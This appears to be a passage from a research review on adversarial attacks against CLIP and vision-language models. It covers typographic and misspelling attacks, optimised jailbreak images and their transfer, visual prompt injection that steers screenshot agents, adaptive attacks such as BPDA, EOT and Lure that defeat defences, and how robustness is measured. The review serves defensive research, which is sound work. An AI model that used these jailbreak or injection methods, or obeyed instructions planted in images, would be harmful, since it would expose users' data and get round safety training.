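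To measure how often this works, the researchers digitally added words to 1,000 ImageNet photos, printing the word in the same eight places on each photo. An attack succeeded only if the model's top answer became the class the attacker wanted. In one example, CLIP correctly labeled a photo of a chihuahua, giving "chihuahua" a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the photo, the probability of "chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and "pizza" became the top answer at 83.7%. The table gives results for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, which classified 74.2% of the photos correctly before the attack.

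| Text added to the photo | Class the attacker wanted | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack in the study succeeded 97% of the time. Goh and colleagues searched for text that worked by looking for neurons (single units in the network) that responded strongly to text and trying the short class names one by one, so these rates are for well-chosen words.

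The perturbation budget ε describes this attack poorly because more than 90% of the pixels stay unchanged, while the rest may change from white to black. An encoder that resists changes of 4/255 to every pixel may therefore misclassify an apple with a text label on it.

The word "meow" does not name a Siamese cat, so CLIP must be doing more than matching the written word to the class name. Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to one concept in several forms. One responds to photos of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and dollar signs. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, which summarises the same research, suggests that this abstraction explains CLIP's versatility, including its ability to recognise sketches, cartoons and statues of familiar objects. If so, the same property helps CLIP cope with distribution shift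 and makes typographic attacks possible.

The gap probably comes from the contrastive loss, which rewards any clue that helps match a picture to its caption. If a photo of a shop shows the shop's name and the caption repeats it, the model can easily match them by reading the name. The loss does little to make the model distinguish the written word "teapot" from an actual teapot. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked typographic attacks to the way CLIP's image encoder mixes written and visual concepts, according to *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence.

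LVLMs have the same weakness, and developers cannot simply remove their ability to read text, because people want them to read signs and documents. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes modern LVLMs as highly sensitive to visible text. It cites SceneTAP, an attack that chooses the text's wording, lettering and position to suit the scene and still worked after researchers printed the text and photographed it.

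Visible text can also carry a request that a model might refuse if the user typed it. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 315 harmful requests and FigStep, an existing method that puts the request in an image. Five open models complied with 66.5% of the requests on average under FigStep, compared with 40.6% with no attack. The rate rose from 14.3% to 54.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 46.0% to 88.3% for GLM-4.1V-9B, but fell from 80.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-1.6.

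FigStep also rewords each request, so these results do not isolate the effect of using an image. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving models the same text in typed form and as an image of black letters on a white background. The modality gap is the success rate of the image version minus that of the typed version.

### Spelling changes in the text input

A CLIP-type model compares an image with a text, so an attacker can alter the text instead of the image. This matters when outsiders supply the text. The operator of a fixed classifier writes the class names and can check their spelling, but a photo search or an image generator has to accept whatever its users type.

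Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, measured how much damage one or two wrong characters can do. The attacker may insert, delete or replace up to k characters, so changing "beagle" to "beaglr" is possible with k = 1. They avoided attacks that replace whole words because these often change the meaning, as 56.5% did in one study they cite.

The attacker in their search test wants a query S to return the wrong pictures. They choose an unrelated text T and look for a misspelling S′ whose vector lies as close as possible to T's. With f as the text encoder and d as the number of edits, the objective is

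$$\max_{S':\,d(S,S')\le k}\;\cos\big(f(S'),\,f(T)\big)$$

The search tries many edits and compares the encoder's outputs. The standard CLIP model ranked the right photo first for 49.1% of 1,000 queries on COCO photos, which fell to 37.3% after one edit and 30.7% after two. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that people also use CLIP to filter datasets and detect sexual content, so a misspelt query could let unsuitable pictures through.

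Their fix, called LEAF, is adversarial fine-tuning for the text encoder. It adapts a method they had used for image encoders, FARE, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{S_i':\,d(S_i,S_i')\le k}\;\big\|f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\|^2$$

Here f_CLIP is the original text encoder, which stays frozen, and f_θ is the copy being trained. For each caption, the training procedure searches for the misspelling that moves the copy's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the correct spelling, then updates the copy to bring the two outputs closer together. Training used 80,000 captions and needs no images or class labels. The new encoder's outputs stay close to the original's, so it can replace the original in a larger system without retraining the other parts.

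The main practical obstacle was that the inner search was slow. Charmer, an existing attack, took about 118 seconds per batch of 128 captions at its stronger setting. LEAF instead tests 50 random positions in each caption, keeps the most damaging one, and then tests 50 random characters there, which took 3.2 seconds per batch. In a short training run on a smaller CLIP model, the faster search gave 59.8% robust accuracy, almost the same as Charmer's 60.2%.

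Training also has to exclude edits that produce another English word. "Cat" and "car" differ by one letter, and an encoder that learns to give them the same vector can no longer distinguish cats from cars. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained without this restriction, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

They tested the encoders on two tasks, sorting news articles by topic and classifying ImageNet photos. The news attack changed one character, and the photo attack had a budget of 2/255. These are the results for the CLIP model ViT-L/14:

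| Encoders made robust | News, clean | News, attacked | Photos, clean | Photos, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.4% | 44.7% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Image encoder only | 78.7% | 44.5% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| Text encoder only | 73.9% | 60.1% | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| Both | 78.0% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 46.0% |

A single wrong character lowered the standard model's accuracy on the news task by almost 30 points. The robust text encoder reduced that loss to about 14 points and lowered clean accuracy on the task by only half a point. It didn't help with attacked photos, nor did a robust image encoder help with misspelt news. Larger models were just as fragile. The standard ViT-g/14 fell from 67.3% to 35.8% on the news task, and a robust text encoder raised its accuracy under attack to 47.4%.

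The robust encoder also improved search. With both encoders robust, ViT-L/14 ranked the right photo first for 48.7% of clean queries, 45.1% after one edit and 40.2% after two. On the news task, training with one edit also helped against attacks that made more edits. Standard CLIP's accuracy fell almost to zero at four edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter the image and the text together, so the results with both encoders robust may overstate how well the model resists such attacks.

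CLIP's text encoder learns from captions as people wrote them, and the contrastive loss does not require a misspelt caption to get nearly the same vector as the correct one. The encoder also works with pieces of words rather than letters, so one wrong letter can replace a familiar piece with several unfamiliar ones.

### Jailbreak images

A jailbreak image, sent with a harmful request, makes a chat model comply despite its safety training. In 2023, two groups showed that the targeted attack on large vision-language models (LVLMs) can produce such images.

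Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, collected 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to y_m, and looked for an image that made all of them more likely:

$$\min_{x'\in B}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}-\log p(y_i\mid x')$$

B is the set of images the attacker may use. In some tests it contained every image within 16/255 of a panda photo, and in others every possible image. A user who attacks a chatbot directly has nobody to hide the image from, so allowing only small changes to the image makes the attack harder without making it more realistic.

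The image is optimised only on examples of harmful text, not on harmful requests. Yet it also made the models carry out many requests unrelated to those examples, including requests for instructions for violent crimes. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen language model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. Here, the optimised image adapts the model to produce harmful text. They saw the effect on three open models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA, with full access to the weights.

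In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make the model's answer contain toxic words from a list, a narrower goal that is easier to measure. Their objective covers only the start of the answer, because they found that a model usually continues with harmful text once it begins with it. They distinguish a malicious user, who wants a forbidden answer, from a malicious third party, who plants content that an honest user's assistant will later process. Jailbreaks usually involve the first kind of attacker, and prompt injection involves the second.

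Both groups found images much easier to optimise than text. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, for example from 120 to 121, and the gradient gives the direction that helps. In text, the gradient can point to a better vector for a position in the prompt, but usually no word has that vector, so the attacker has to try substituting whole words and check each substitution.

Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4, where an image takes up the same space in the model's input as 32 tokens of text. Optimising 32 tokens for the same objective took about 12 times as much computing as optimising the image. The image also gives the attacker far more options, since there are about 10^362,507 possible images of 224 × 224 pixels but at most 10^128 texts of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

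Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text attacks, and the better one succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna. They then built test cases for which they had already found a successful text by brute force, and the attacks still failed to find it. The low success rates therefore reflected weak search and were not evidence that safety training protects models against text attacks. They predicted that better text attacks would work, and within weeks Zou and colleagues published one, called GCG, that also worked on commercial chatbots.

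Jailbreak images can get past safety training because that training mostly uses the kind of requests people write. Carlini and colleagues note that current methods do not specifically account for optimised inputs. Instruction tuning on images can also weaken a model's refusals, but jailbreak images work even on models whose refusals have not been weakened.

### The dispute over transfer

A jailbreak image would be much more dangerous if it also worked on models whose weights the attacker cannot see. Qi and colleagues reported some transfer between their three models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) interpreted that result as an increase in the other models' toxic language rather than full jailbreaks. They also tested transfer on a much larger scale.

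Researchers tested jailbreak images on more than 40 open models that differed in their image encoders, language models and training data. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one. That image worked on all eight models but on none outside the group.

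Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between very similar models. They took four models with the same starting weights and gave three of them extra training data. An image made for the first model raised its harmfulness score to about 87.5%, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. When they kept training a model on the same data, an image made for an early version gradually lost its effect. An image made for eight close relatives of a target worked almost perfectly on most targets, but few attackers have access to that many close relatives of a commercial model. They explicitly leave open the possibility that transferable jailbreak images exist.

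This result is surprising because images optimised on open models often make commercial models name the wrong subject. Rando and colleagues found the same failure independently in 2024. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) accept it and offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer because different models learn similar responses to the same input, while attacks on a model's internal vectors usually do not because each model arranges those vectors in its own way.

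They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes a score w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for input x and w is a list of weights. A second network gives the same score for every input, but its internal vectors are a rotated version of the first network's. Any change to x affects both scores equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal vector, the first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions and the best δ against the first network, the effect on the second network is on average

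$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times as large, ignoring its sign. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.2%, and half the time the change goes in the wrong direction.

In experiments with 16 LVLMs, Gupta and colleagues optimised text jailbreaks on two models at a time and tested them on the other 14. Some worked every time on a new model, while others never worked. The researchers also compared the vectors that models produce for the same images just after the projection layer, and found that no two models had similar ones. When they optimised those vectors directly against the language model, leaving out the encoder and the projection layer, the attacks transferred. They conclude that differences between projection layers stop jailbreak images from transferring.

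The explanation fits these experiments, but it treats an image as a change to the language model's internal vectors. Every model also receives the image file in the same form, and attacks on image content do transfer between models. They may transfer because they move the image towards something all the models have learned to recognise, such as an elephant. A jailbreak image may instead need a pattern that has no ordinary meaning and affects only one combination of encoder, projection layer and language model.

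Cui and colleagues dispute the failure itself. In 2026 they reported that one image, made on Qwen2-VL-7B alone, jailbroke models from other families. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, five other open models complied 52.2% of the time on average, against 6.0% with no attack. Part of that increase comes from the text that accompanies the image, as their test without the image shows:

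| Model | No attack | Attack's text, no image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. The image makes a large difference on the other three models, including GLM, which comes from a different developer than the model used to make the image. The image therefore transfers between models, so the 2024 failure to transfer does not hold for every kind of jailbreak image. It does seem to hold for some earlier methods. Cui and colleagues ran one that optimises an image and a text together, and it succeeded 70.0% of the time on the model it was made for but only 5.2% on the others.

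Their results for commercial models are much weaker. On GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, average success rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. All three are small or old models, and the test left out the most harmful requests. The percentages look consistent with about 50 requests per model. If so, the rise from 6% to 16% for Claude 3 Haiku would be about five more answers. An earlier method did almost as well on GPT-4.1-nano. The experiment shows that transfer to commercial models is possible, but it provides little evidence about the largest current ones.

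The images may transfer because they contain patterns that look like letters. Cui and colleagues argue that models trained to read text respond to these patterns in similar ways. FigStep, which uses plain text and no optimisation, supports this idea. On average, it succeeded on 66.5% of the 315 requests, against 71.1% for the optimised image, and it did better than that image on GLM-4.1V-9B. However, an attacker using FigStep needs a new picture for every request.

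### Instructions on web pages and screens

In prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker places instructions in content that the user's assistant will process, and the assistant follows them. The risk is greatest with agents, which can click, type and send messages.

*SnapGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to detect these attacks, describes an agent that works from screenshots. At step t, the model receives the prompt p, which contains the developer's and the user's instructions, the history h_t of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot x_t. It then chooses an action:

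$$a_t=\pi(p,\,h_t,\,x_t)$$

The attacker controls part of x_t and wants to change a_t. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare prices for dog beds, and one of the pages might contain an instruction to forward the user's email. The attacker only has to put something on a page the agent will visit, and needs no access to the model or the user's computer. They could also use the small pixel changes described earlier, but visible text does not require optimisation.

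Researchers have studied attackers with different levels of control over the page. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes an earlier attack that used conspicuous pop-ups to distract agents and get them to click on whatever the attacker had chosen. *MIRAGE* assumes a weaker attacker, who cannot change the structure of a trusted website and controls only one limited area of it. This is closer to the position of someone who can post a picture on someone else's site.

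*VPI-Bench* (2025) measured how often attacks succeeded in 306 test cases on five platforms. The highest success rate was 100% against browser agents, which work inside a web browser, and 51% against computer-use agents, which operate a computer more generally. These figures are for agents from mid-2025. Existing defences gave only limited protection.

Even a low success rate can be a problem for an agent that visits many pages. Suppose an agent encounters 20 injections and its defence lets each one through independently with a probability of 5%. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. One success may be enough to harm the user if the agent can access their email or bank account.

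A safeguard's success rate also depends on the attacker. A detector may stop every injection in a fixed test set but miss one that an attacker has reworded to get past it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore concludes that developers need to design and test defences against adaptive attackers.

Developers train these models to follow written instructions and to read text in images, but neither skill teaches a model whose instructions to follow. Screenshots make this harder because they show the website's own text, a stranger's comment and an advertisement as pixels in the same picture, without the page code that might help to tell them apart. According to *SnapGuard*, agents cannot distinguish harmless page content from malicious content. Training a model to ignore all text on a page would stop many injections, but the agent could then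 no longer do tasks that require reading the page, such as comparing prices.

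## How is robustness measured, and when can a reported figure be trusted?

A robust accuracy of 30% means that a particular attack failed to mislead the model on 30% of the test images. A better attack might succeed on some of those, so the figure is an upper limit on the model's robustness on that test set. How close it is to the true value depends on how hard the researchers tried to break the model. They have to decide what the attacker knows, how large the changes may be, how to search for them, and whether to attack the defence as well as the model. The scoring method and the number of test images also add error.

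### What the attacker knows and may change

Readers can't always tell from the labels "white-box" and "black-box" what the attacker knows. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tests defences that process each image when CLIP classifies it. The attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the defence, and the paper calls this the standard white-box setting. Malik and colleagues use the label "black-box" for the same kind of attacker in one of their tests, where the attacker has LLaVA's weights and gradients but doesn't know how the user processes the image.

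Attacks are much weaker when they are designed against a different version of the model from the one being tested. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered COCO photos by up to 4/255 to mislead LLaVA with its ordinary CLIP encoder. When LLaVA instead used FARE, their adversarially fine-tuned encoder, its captions for the same altered photos scored 105.3, about the same as on unaltered photos. The score fell to 40.9 when they attacked the FARE version directly.

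The attack budget matters just as much. At 4/255, none of 150 targeted attacks on the FARE version succeeded. Malik and colleagues retrained FARE for larger images and found that targeted attacks largely succeeded again at 8/255. Defenders don't know the budget in advance, yet *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) notes that test-time defences usually fix the strength of their correction for a narrow range of budgets. Results at several budgets are therefore more useful than a result at only one.

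### AutoAttack

Someone who runs PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice can make a fragile model look robust. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four.

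Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts PGD's step size as it runs. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget, large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It checks progress at set points during its 100 steps, and if the loss has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps cover the whole range and the smaller later ones make finer changes, whereas PGD with a fixed step can keep overshooting the small region where the loss is highest.

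The two versions use different losses. One uses the ordinary classification loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the beagle example, the scores were 30 for "beagle" and 25 for "basset hound", which gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.007, and the gradient is proportional to that probability. If a defender multiplied all the scores by ten, the predictions would stay the same but the probability would fall to about 2 × 10⁻²². A computer may round a gradient that small to zero, which leaves the attacker no direction to follow. The other version of APGD avoids this with the difference of logits ratio:

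$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the third-highest score is 20, the loss is −(30 − 25)/(30 − 20) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the loss.

The remaining two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, without using gradients. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave 40% of the images correctly classified, but only 25% are correctly classified under both, the robust accuracy is 25%.

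### Staged attacks on LVLMs

AutoAttack needs a fixed list of classes, but an LVLM answers in free text. Each step of an attack on those answers also involves running a large language model, so Schlarmann and colleagues attack LVLMs in stages and run the most compute-intensive attack only on images where the earlier attacks failed.

Suppose a benchmark accepts both "dog" and "beagle" as answers to "What animal is this?". An attack that only makes "dog" less likely may lead the model to answer "beagle", which still counts as correct. The first stage therefore runs APGD several times, using a different reference answer or caption each time. After each run, the researchers set aside the images whose score has fallen below a threshold. These runs use half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits and can round small gradients to zero. The last stage attacks the remaining images at single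 precision (32 bits), which is slower but stronger. For question answering, the researchers also run targeted attacks that push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

Malik and colleagues compared a single APGD run with a staged attack of this kind, which they call APGD-Ensemble. The table gives LLaVA's average scores at 8/255 on four question-answering datasets and two captioning datasets. All the encoders except CLIP's were adversarially trained.

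| Image encoder | Questions, one run | Questions, ensemble | Captions, one run | Captions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 12.5% | 0% | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Sim-CLIP | 21.8% | 13.1% | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| FARE | 25.9% | 14.2% | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 32.5% | 25.9% | 64.1 | 41.6 |

With FARE, LLaVA answers 25.9% of the questions correctly under a single run and 14.2% under the ensemble, so the weaker single-run attack makes it look almost twice as robust. The choice of attack also affects comparisons between encoders. FARE's lead over Sim-CLIP in captioning shrinks from 8.7 points under a single run to 1.9 under the ensemble. On OKVQA, a question-answering dataset, both score about 23% under a single run, but under the ensemble Sim-CLIP scores 12.8% and FARE 8.1%.

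A stronger attack can also make a defence's benefit mostly disappear. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that changing the prompt, for example by warning the model that someone may have altered the image, made LVLMs more robust to a single APGD run. Malik and colleagues tested four such changes against the ensemble, including placing random text before the question. The changes helped only marginally with the ordinary CLIP encoder, though they still helped models whose encoders were already robust.

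Targeted attacks need many more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues ran theirs for 10,000 steps and found that the attacks succeeded much less often with only 500. A low success rate from a short targeted attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Even a long attack fails if the gradient gives no useful direction. Gradient masking happens when a defence spoils the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The reported robust accuracy may then be close to the clean accuracy. But changing a pixel from 119 to 123 changes its rounded value from 112 to 128, so adversarial examples can remain.

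An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Against rounding, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real rounding when computing the model's output but computes the gradient as if rounding left every value unchanged. This gradient is approximate but usually good enough to guide the search.

Random defences call for another method. If the defender adds fresh noise to each image, a perturbation that works on one noisy copy may fail on the next. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker averages the gradient over k random copies:

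$$g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,t_j(x),\,y)$$

where t_j(x) is the image after the jth random version of the defence. The averaged gradient favours changes that work on most copies, at k times the cost. *PurSAMERE* (2026) combines BPDA and EOT to test purification, a defence in which the defender cleans the image before classifying it. It also tests a purifier with fixed random numbers against an attacker who knows them.

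Malik and colleagues used EOT to test random noise as a defence for LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Adding noise to the image raised scores under the ensemble attack from almost nothing to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged over several noisy copies. It also raised the cosine similarity between the visual features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. But the defence did not hold against a fully white-box adaptive attacker, so they recommend it only against attackers who know less.

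### Test-time defences for CLIP

A test-time defence leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and processes the image, the prompt or the resulting vectors for each new input. This takes far less compute than adversarial training, and the reported results are often better. Fu and Zhang compared both approaches on nine datasets under ten-step PGD at 1/255. They reported an average robust accuracy of 38.7% for TTC, a test-time defence, and 21.1% for TeCoA, a CLIP encoder adversarially fine-tuned on class labels. They concluded that defences without training perform better, but they don't mention any attack designed specifically against those defences.

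TTC stands for test-time counterattack and comes from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). The defender runs a short PGD attack on each incoming image to find a small change η that moves its vector as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\;\|u(x+\eta)-u(x)\|$$

An attacked image may lie in a small region of wrong answers, and the counterattack is meant to push it out.

Su and Balogh (2025) re-tested TTC with adaptive attacks, alongside their own defence, ATAC. ATAC makes five flipped or rotated copies of the image and compares each copy's vector with the original's. The differences point in scattered directions for a clean image, but mostly the same way for an attacked one. If the differences' average cosine similarity with their mean direction exceeds 0.85, ATAC shifts the image's vector along that direction before classification.

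They ran two adaptive attacks on each defence. The Lure attack on TTC searches for an image whose vector the counterattack can hardly move. The Lure attack on ATAC triggers the correction and raises the loss over the whole process, while the Avoid attack on ATAC is designed to keep the correction from triggering. The table gives average robust accuracy on six datasets at 4/255.

| Defence | PGD on CLIP alone | Lure | Avoid |
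|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |

Su and Balogh had an interest in making TTC look weak, but the attack that almost eliminated its robustness came from TTC's own paper. ATAC also lost most of its robustness. Su and Balogh count the extra time needed to attack ATAC as an advantage, but the attack still takes only about 0.65 seconds per image.

These results undo the apparent advantage over adversarial fine-tuning. On the same six datasets and at the same budget, TeCoA averages 6.8% under ordinary PGD, which already attacks the whole model because TeCoA has no extra processing step. TTC outperforms TeCoA only if the attacker ignores TTC's defence. When attacks take the defences into account, TTC scores lower than TeCoA and ATAC scores about the same as TeCoA. A stronger attack would probably lower TeCoA's score somewhat.

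ATAC's results under ordinary PGD already showed that the attack was clearly failing to find image changes that would fool the model. Over 13 datasets, ATAC's robust accuracy was 80.9%, well above its clean accuracy of 60.2%, which is impossible under a sound attack. When Su and Balogh raised the budget to 127.5/255, robust accuracy on another set of six datasets rose to 88.7%. That budget lets an attacker turn every photo into the same grey square, so no model can do better than guess.

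Su and Balogh traced the problem to the attack's objective. When an attack only raises the loss of the correct label, it moves the vector directly away from that label, and ATAC can detect and reverse the movement. Targeted attacks reveal less about the correct label, and they lowered robust accuracy to 35.4%. Fixed settings make results comparable but don't make an attack adaptive. For example, Su and Balogh report similarly high robustness under AutoAttack, so it would not have exposed the weakness.

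*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) describes existing test-time defences as generally vulnerable to attacks designed around them. One possible exception is CLIPure, which cleans CLIP's vectors instead of the image. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that CLIPure classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly on one test set, and scores 90.0% under AutoAttack and 83.0% under BPDA. These figures come from a competitor with no reason to flatter CLIPure, but the competitor tested its own method the same way, and a weak attack would inflate both methods' scores. Papers on newer defences also report high scores, such as 60.7% on attacked ImageNet photos in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), compared with 0.6% for undefended CLIP. Given what happened to TTC and ATAC, such a score is comparable with that of an adversarially trained model only if the attack was adaptive.

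### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an image within a given limit can alter the model's answer, a guarantee that an attack cannot provide. A model's certified accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly with such a proof. Its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy measured under attack.

The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. The defender adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, it stays the same for every change δ with

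$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the total squared change and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 gives a total of about 6.1, ten times more than the certificate covers. The guarantee would cover a change to every value of only about 0.4/255.

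Certification also takes a lot of computation, because the model must run many times for each image, and Su and Balogh note that smoothing often lowers clean accuracy. Certification is even harder to apply to an LVLM, because noisy copies of the same image may produce hundreds of differently worded answers with no clear majority.

### Scores, judges and benchmarks

Classification is the easiest output to score, but average accuracy can still mislead. Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE beats TeCoA by 32.4% to 31.9% in average robust accuracy over 13 datasets at 4/255. One of the datasets, PCAM, tests whether a model can tell if a tissue sample contains a tumour, so a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time, with or without an attack. FARE scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% on attacked ones, which suggests that it almost always gives the same answer.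 Without PCAM, both encoders average about 31% and FARE's lead disappears.

Captions are harder to score. CIDEr scores a caption by how closely its wording matches reference captions, so a correct caption in unusual words scores badly, while one that names the wrong animal but gets the rest right may keep part of its score. A fall from 39 to 13 therefore doesn't measure what share of captions are misleading. The staged attack also stops altering a photo once its caption scores below the threshold, so some scores could have gone lower.

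Schlarmann and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target text. This is easy to check automatically, but it counts a close paraphrase as a failure, even though a user who reads "sell all your shares" instead of "sell your stocks" gets the same bad advice.

A jailbreak success rate should be compared with the rate for unaltered images. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA on 40 harmful prompts and got harmful answers to 12 with an unaltered image and 24 with an adversarial image perturbed by up to 16/255. With FARE, the count rose only from 13 to 15. Reporting only the 15 would make the attack look moderately effective, although it added just two harmful answers. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since better jailbreak attacks may follow.

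Many studies use another model or a classifier to judge whether an answer is harmful. A word list or toxicity classifier may flag an insulting refusal and miss politely worded instructions for a crime. Let s be the true rate of harmful answers, f the share of harmless answers that the judge flags by mistake, and m the share of harmful answers that it misses. The measured rate is

$$s(1-m)+(1-s)f$$

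If a judge counts 5% of failed attacks as successes and misses 10% of successful ones, a true attack success rate of 2% appears as 6.7% and a true rate of 80% appears as 73%. These errors make the gap between weak and strong attacks look smaller than it is. Researchers can correct for this if they check a random sample of the judge's decisions by hand and report both error rates.

Benchmarks make studies easier to compare by fixing the test cases. AdvBench supplies harmful instructions in text, MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful questions with related pictures, and VPI-Bench exposes agents to injected instructions. As with injection detectors, a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail against an adaptive attacker. These benchmarks also need to measure usefulness, because a chat model that refuses every request or an agent that never opens a web page would get a perfect safety score.

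### Wrong labels and missing answers

Test sets contain errors too. Suppose a beagle photo has the label "teapot". A good model answers "beagle", which counts as a mistake before any attack begins. If a share w of the test labels is wrong and the model never gives those wrong labels, a true robust accuracy r appears as

$$(1-w)\,r$$

If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 38%, and a perfect model scores 95%. Such errors lower every model's score by the same proportion, so they rarely change a ranking.

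Systematic label errors can bias a comparison of robustness between models. If the training and test data both label many beagles as basset hounds, a model that has learned this mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it under attack, while a model that correctly identifies beagles is scored as wrong. A fair comparison between training on clean labels and training on noisy ones needs a test set that doesn't contain the same errors.

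Correcting the labels after an attack doesn't fully repair the result. An attack on a beagle photo mislabelled "teapot" pushes the model away from "teapot", so it may leave the answer "beagle" unchanged. If researchers then rescore the saved image with the correct label, the model appears robust to an attack that never targeted its correct answer. They have to rerun the attack with the correct label.

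Incomplete lists of correct answers can make a model look more or less robust than it is. If the attacker works from too few reference answers, the model may switch to another accepted answer and still score as correct, which overstates its robustness. If the scoring list omits "puppy", a model that switches from "dog" to "puppy" loses the point for a correct answer, which understates its robustness.

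### Sampling error

Most LVLM studies attack only a few hundred images per dataset because each attack is slow. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A figure of 30% measured on 500 images has a margin of error of about ±4 points. The difference between FARE's 25.9% and 14.2% is far larger than its margin of error, especially since each figure averages four datasets of 500 images. A difference of two or three points between defences on a single dataset could easily be due to chance.

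Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose defence A classifies 150 of 500 attacked images correctly and defence B classifies 165 correctly, a difference of three percentage points. If each defence were tested on an independent set of images, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±5.8 points. If both are tested on the same images and only 65 results differ, the margin falls to about ±3.1 points. Few papers report the number of disagreements, although the researchers already have it.

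The formula breaks down when an attack never succeeds, because it then gives a margin of zero. With no successes in n independent trials, the highest success rate still consistent with the data at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

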